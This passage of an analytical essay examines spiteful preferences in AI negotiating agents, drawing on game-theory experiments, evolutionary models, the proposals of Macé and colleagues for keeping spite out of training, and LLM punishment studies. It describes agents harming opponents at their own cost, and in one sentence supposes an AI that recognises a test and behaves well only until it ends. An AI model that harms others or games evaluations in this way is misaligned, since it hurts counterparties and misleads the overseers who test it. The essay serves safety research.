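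Picking participants at random also offers some protection, since a hostile movement can't fill the sample with its members as it could with open sign-up. But this works only against organised minorities, because a random sample of the town would still be about three quarters majority speakers.

### Grievances that sound like hatred

A filter that misses politely worded attacks may also remove complaints from angry victims. Suppose Tomas submits the rule "Never help landlords, they are thieves." A moderator who removes hateful statements would probably remove this one but admit the polite proposal to drop the minority's language. Judging submissions by tone therefore favours people who know how to write for officials. It will also exclude some of the people with the strongest complaints, because people who have suffered a real wrong are often angry about it.

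Moderators could rewrite such a statement instead of deleting it. They might suggest that the assistant "should not help a landlord charge more than the law allows", and ask Tomas whether he meant this. If he agrees, his complaint goes forward without the insult. If he insists that landlords should get no help even with lawful business, he wants more than protection from overcharging. Asking him is essential. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals directly with participants, so its interpretation may not match what they intended.

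Rewriting would not stop the language rule, because its supporters would accept any neutral wording. To stop it, the town had to look at the effects or require both opinion groups to agree, but these methods can also defeat Tomas's proposal. If his proposal stops a landlord from overcharging by 200 units, the landlord loses 200 and the tenants gain 200, so adding up their welfare gives no reason to adopt it. If landlords form one of the opinion groups, they can block it.

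The two cases differ because the landlords have no right to the money, but the minority has a reasonable claim to a public service it helps pay for. A developer who wants to block the language rule but allow Tomas's has to decide what each group is entitled to. Knowing everyone's motives would not be enough, since Tomas might hate his landlord more than anyone in the town hates the minority.

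## Whether an AI negotiator should be spiteful

Suppose Bruno and Anna each let an AI agent negotiate for them. Bruno's agent might be spiteful towards Anna because Bruno is, or it might be spiteful even though nobody asked it to be. Someone who thinks an agent should faithfully represent a spiteful client can still object to an agent that is spiteful regardless of who its client is. A client who isn't spiteful may also have a reason to want a spiteful agent.

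### Why a selfish person might send a spiteful agent

*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 remark that a rational player may do well to "select irrational agents". If Anna's agent is selfish and Bruno's has a hostility weight of 0.5, the Nash solution raises Bruno's share of 1 unit from half to two thirds, just as if he were hostile himself. Bruno doesn't need to be hostile to benefit, because he keeps the extra money.

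Anna has the same reason to send a spiteful agent. If both agents have h = 0.5, the split is even again, but each refuses anything below a third, so a misjudged demand is more likely to end the talks. Suppose one in five negotiations between two such agents fails. The table gives Bruno's average share, then Anna's.

| | Anna sends a selfish agent | Anna sends a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno sends a selfish agent | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
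| Bruno sends a spiteful agent | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Anna and Bruno each do better with a spiteful agent, whatever the other does. So both send one, and each ends up with 0.40 instead of 0.50. This holds as long as fewer than a third of the talks between spiteful agents fail.

If the agents are more hostile, the choice becomes a game of Chicken. An agent with h = 2 gets 0.83 from a selfish opponent, but two such agents can't reach a deal. Anna does best against such an agent by sending a selfish one, which gets her 0.17. If neither person knows which agent the other will send, then in the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each sends the hostile agent two thirds of the time. Four in nine negotiations then fail, and each person averages 0.28.

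Letting people choose the exact level of hostility doesn't help, because each side gains by moving closer to the point where no deal is possible. If Anna's agent has a weight of 0.5, Bruno does best by giving his agent a weight of 2, the highest that still allows a deal, and he gets two thirds. But if he has misjudged her agent and its weight is 0.6, no split is acceptable to both.

Potters and Yang tested whether people choose agents this way. They put 180 participants into pairs of a principal and an agent. The principal decided how much the agent's reward would depend on the rival principal's earnings, and everyone saw the choice before the agents played. In one version, the agents' choices were strategic substitutes, meaning that when one side acts more aggressively, the other does best by acting less aggressively. Firms deciding how much to produce are the usual example, and bargaining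 demands are similar.

Under their payoff formula, each principal gets about 73.5 points if both agents are selfish. If one principal gives her agent a hostility weight of 0.29, she gets 75.7 and her rival gets 66.1. If both do it, each gets 67.2. So the principals face the same dilemma as Anna and Bruno, even though talks cannot fail. In this version, participants gave their agents hostile incentives in 73.6 per cent of cases, and the average weight was close to the prediction.

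In the other version, the choices were strategic complements, meaning that when one side pushes harder, the other does too. For example, when one firm raises its price, a higher price becomes profitable for the other. Theory predicts that principals will choose altruistic agents in this case, but they chose hostile ones about 60 per cent of the time. Potters and Yang's explanation is that agents already cooperated more than predicted, so principals had little to gain by encouraging more cooperation. They also report an earlier experiment by Huck and colleagues in which owners usually rewarded managers only for the firm's own profits. So people don't always give their agents spiteful aims, but they sometimes do even where theory predicts that altruistic agents would serve them better.

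### What the other side has to know

A spiteful agent earns its client more only if the other side knows it is spiteful. In the production game, a principal who secretly gave her agent a weight of 0.29 would get 72.5 points against a selfish opponent, less than the 73.5 she would get with a selfish agent. Her agent would produce too much, and the rival wouldn't cut back in response.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that secret instructions can influence an opponent, though not always helpfully, whereas some economists had concluded that they can't. In their ultimatum game, responders whose arrangement with a delegate was hidden from the proposer got less, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers. AI agents may have the same problem. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people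 will think it less appropriate for a language model than for a person to reject a human's offer. If proposers therefore expect AI agents to give in, a client with a stubborn agent would have to make its instructions public and show that they couldn't be changed during the negotiation.

### Which preferences survive selection

The same reasoning applies when agents' preferences spread through success instead of being chosen. In models of "indirect evolution", players do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many players of each type there are in the next generation. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (working paper 1994, published 1998), Bester and Güth found that which preferences spread depends on whether the players' choices are complements or substitutes.

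In Potters and Yang's figures for substitutes, one spiteful player among selfish ones earns 75.7 while the others earn 73.5, so spite spreads. Once everyone is spiteful, a selfish newcomer earns 66.1 while the spiteful players earn 67.2, so selfishness can't return, although everyone is now poorer. With complements, one altruist among selfish players earns 45.6 while the others earn 44.4, because the altruist's effort encourages more effort in return. In a population of altruists with the predicted weight, each player earns 67.2.

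*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes the same results in terms of side effects. Altruism is stable in Bester and Güth's model, where each player's effort benefits the other. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to show that spite can be stable where effort harms the other player. The two descriptions are equivalent for the payoff formula above.

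Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite was evolutionarily stable under a wide range of conditions, but that only selfish preferences were stable when players lacked information about each other's preferences. According to Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, a particular mixture of altruists and envious people can also be stable in contests, and both types do better than a population of narrowly selfish players.

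Competition between agents could favour spite if the agents can read each other's preferences and if pushing harder makes opponents back off. That doesn't make spite a good thing to build into an agent. A company that supplied agents to both Anna and Bruno could avoid the dilemma by making all of them selfish, but companies that supply only one side have no incentive to do this.

### Representing a client who is hostile

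Suppose Bruno himself has h = 0.5. An agent that completely ignored his hostility might accept 0.3 for him when he would rather have no deal. The agent would then have failed to represent him, even if his hostility deserves no weight.

Bruno's agent can avoid this without sharing his hostility if he tells it to accept no less than a third. Anna loses nothing from this minimum, because two selfish agents would have settled on an even split anyway. An agent with a minimum also behaves differently from a hostile one when something can be wasted. Offered a choice between an even split of 100 and an outcome of 45 for Bruno and 30 for Anna, an agent with only a minimum takes the even split, while an agent with h = 0.5 takes the second outcome, which wastes 25.

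Bruno gets less under this arrangement than the two thirds a hostile agent would have got him. He could order his agent to refuse anything less than two thirds, and he would get it if Anna believed the order was final. That is a threat made for gain, and selfish clients can make it too. It also fails more easily than mild spite, because two agents that both insist on two thirds can't reach an agreement.

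The best argument for representing a client's hostility in full is that the agent works for the client and isn't an arbitrator. Anna has her own agent, and she can refuse a deal. But her right to refuse doesn't spare her the sixth of a unit she loses to Bruno's spite, and it doesn't protect third parties. A minimum share gives Bruno a fair degree of control over what his agent signs, so the agent has little need to seek Anna's loss as well.

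### How spite changes an AI's willingness to risk conflict

Macé and colleagues address whether an AI should have hostile preferences of its own. They worry about powerful AI systems that bargain without knowing what their opponents will accept. Each system must choose between a safe compromise and a tougher demand that might lead to conflict. Spite makes the tougher demand more attractive because the other side's losses make conflict feel less bad and winning it more rewarding.

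To separate the two effects, suppose an agent can either propose an even split of 1 unit, which the other side will certainly accept, or demand 0.8. If the other side rejects the demand, both get nothing.

| | Selfish agent | Agent with h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of an even split | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utility if the demand succeeds | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Utility if the talks fail | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success needed to make the demand worthwhile | 63% | 36% |

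Compared with the even split, the selfish agent loses 0.50 if the demand fails and gains 0.30 if it succeeds. The spiteful agent loses only 0.25 and gains 0.45, so it will make the demand even if it expects the other side to refuse slightly more than six times in ten.

Macé and colleagues note that spite needn't increase the overall damage from conflict, since opponents may give way to an agent they know to be spiteful. But they also warn that a spiteful AI might harm others even when there is nothing to bargain over, simply because it values the harm, and that spite could stop AI systems that share human goals from forming alliances to deter those that don't.

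Macé and colleagues single out preferences because an AI has reason to preserve its own. Even if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended, they might still keep spite out of it, and that benefit could last. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that this is possible. It depends on whether developers can predict which motives training produces, and whether early motives survive into the finished system.

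### How training could produce spite, and how to avoid it

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might select for spite. The table pairs each with the suggested changes from their paper that seem most relevant to it.

| How spite could arise | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| As a commitment: opponents concede to an agent they believe will bear the cost of conflict | Remove games like Chicken from training |
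| As a shortcut to a high score: the training rewards harm to others | Score agents on absolute results, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills |
| By copying people: the human examples include pointless retaliation | Instruct the people who provide examples, and filter the data |
| By faulty generalisation: a useful habit spreads to cases where it does only harm | Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful behaviour in them |

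Relative scoring could teach an AI negotiator to be spiteful. If a developer keeps whichever agent finishes further ahead of its opponent, an outcome of 45 to 30 beats one of 50 to 50, even though it wastes 25 units. This isn't yet spite, because the agent is only trying to win a competition that the developer set up. But an agent that learns to lower its opponent's score may keep doing so when no reward depends on it, and it would then be acting out of spite.

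Training can also fail to correct a punishment that is too severe. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would answer a single betrayal by refusing to cooperate ever again. Neither betrays the other, so neither ever carries out the punishment, and training never makes it milder. The flaw appears only when someone makes a mistake after release.

Some remedies could interfere with other work. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum games for safety methods that need them, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other. They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others, to offset any pressure towards spite. They accept that developers would need to know that such changes don't make their systems much less capable.

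Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that, under their proposal, opponents may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. In the bargaining table above, an agent that goes from h = 0.5 to zero loses a sixth of a unit against a selfish opponent, if the opponent notices. They expect the effect to be small, because opponents may not know what determines the AI's preferences or may have already fixed their own policies. And if the AI doesn't share its developers' goals, a worse deal for the AI is no loss to the developers. Macé and colleagues judge reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

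Their reply about missing information seems right, but it also weakens part of their worry. If opponents can't see how spiteful an AI is, removing the spite sacrifices little, but spite is also unlikely to arise as a commitment. Both the danger of spite and the sacrifice in removing it are greater if opponents can see it. The other three routes to spite don't depend on what opponents can see, so the case for removing relative scoring and filtering out pointless retaliation holds either way.

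### Punishing to deter, or punishing for its own sake

An agent that never punished cheating would be easy to exploit. Macé and colleagues therefore want AI systems to punish some uncooperative behaviour in order to deter it, not out of a desire to see the offender suffer.

Suppose Anna's agent can gain 10 units by cheating, and the chance of discovery is one half. A penalty a little above 20 makes cheating unprofitable. If Bruno's agent accepts an extra loss to impose a penalty of 60, deterrence doesn't explain the choice, unless Bruno's agent has overestimated the gain or underestimated the chance of discovery.

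A single punishment is weak evidence of whether an agent is spiteful or wants to deter others, even if it comes in the last round, when no later behaviour can change. A deterrent may work only if the agent will carry it out in the last round too, so an agent with no taste for harm might have adopted a fixed policy of doing so. Other situations separate the two motives better.

| Situation | Agent that punishes only to deter | Agent with a taste for punishment |
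|---|---|---|
| A smaller penalty would deter equally well | Chooses the smaller one | May pay for the larger one |
| The offender can repay the victim, and this deters equally well | Accepts repayment | Prefers to destroy the money |
| Nobody could have known in advance that this act would bring a penalty, and nobody will learn of it later | Does nothing | Punishes |
| It is the last round, but the offender knew the policy | May punish, to honour the policy | Punishes |

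Anna doesn't need to know which kind of agent she faces as long as she doesn't cheat, because either will deter her. The difference matters once somebody has cheated, or seems to have. Observers could probably tell the two apart by running many such cases, but not by watching ordinary negotiations, where such cases are rare. An AI that recognised the test could also behave well until it ended. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind punishments as well, and say that good tests still need to be developed.

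### What experiments on language models have measured

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested punishment by a bystander. It compared 1,017 people with the same number of simulated participants from each of four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, giving away between 10 and 15. A bystander with 10 points could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing.

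The models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and the odds for DeepSeek-R1 were about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an even split but punished heavily at 16 to 14, and larger inequalities made little further difference. Cost also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

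This pattern most closely matches a retributive preference, or a rule that unfairness should be punished. It doesn't look like spite in the strict sense, because a spiteful observer would also ruin a fair divider when it lost nothing by doing so. It doesn't look like envy either, because after an even split the divider has 15 points and the observer only 10, which would give an envious observer a motive to punish there too.

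Liu and colleagues also found that models punished more when asked to report their emotions. They argue that the models therefore weren't merely reproducing patterns from training text, but the finding doesn't rule that out. In stories, people who describe their anger also act on it, so asking models to report feelings could prompt them to imitate angry people more closely. The design also encouraged imitation by giving each simulated participant the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real one. The points were worth nothing to the models, so their willingness to spend them is weak evidence about h.

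Smaller models have done something that looks more like spite. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player could anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. In three of the six sizes, players received between 0.41 and 0.62 more punishment for each extra token they contributed. The largest model instead punished those who gave less.

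Revenge doesn't explain the punishment of generous players, since being punished in one round was almost unrelated to punishing in the next. Envy doesn't explain it either, because players who contribute more keep less. Spite remains possible, but the models had to write a number beside each name in a list of contributions, and a weak model might have written larger numbers beside larger contributions. The pattern also changed with the wording of the instructions, and one of the three sizes showed the opposite pattern in the first round. Teo treats the result as a secondary observation that needs repeating. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the true amounts may be higher.

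Imitation is an even more obvious explanation in the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce sadness or disgust in language models, and most of them rejected unfair offers more often, as people do. The paper suggests that this may be because descriptions of the game and its emotional effects are common in training data. A model trained on such descriptions can reproduce the human result without having any preference about the proposer's payoff.

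Money-burning games would give better evidence of spite, but there seems to be no published experiment in which language models play them. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), the players were people, who paid to destroy the bonuses of others who had relied on a language model. Other research measures selfishness instead. Teo reports that *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason contribute less in public goods games. Contributing less makes a player richer, so it doesn't require hostility.

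Negotiation tournaments don't isolate spite either. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models faced other kinds of negotiating software. Against the two strongest programs, they did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. These comparisons measure skill, and an agent can do badly through incompetence as easily as through a willingness to sacrifice its own payoff. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a report on a large competition at MIT, relates the agents' dominance to their results, but a domineering agent may only want a larger share for itself.

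No published test clearly separates spite in a language model from imitation of human play. A better test would use a game that doesn't resemble any well-known experiment, and would leave out human personas and emotional prompts. The model would have a task to complete and resources that helped it do so, and it could give up some of them to help or harm another agent that was behind, had done nothing wrong and couldn't retaliate. Researchers would then change the wording and the order of the numbers. If the model kept giving up resources to do harm, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. It might still have picked up the habit from human writing, as Macé and colleagues fear, but a habit that persisted through those changes would be as dangerous in a negotiation as spite from any other source.
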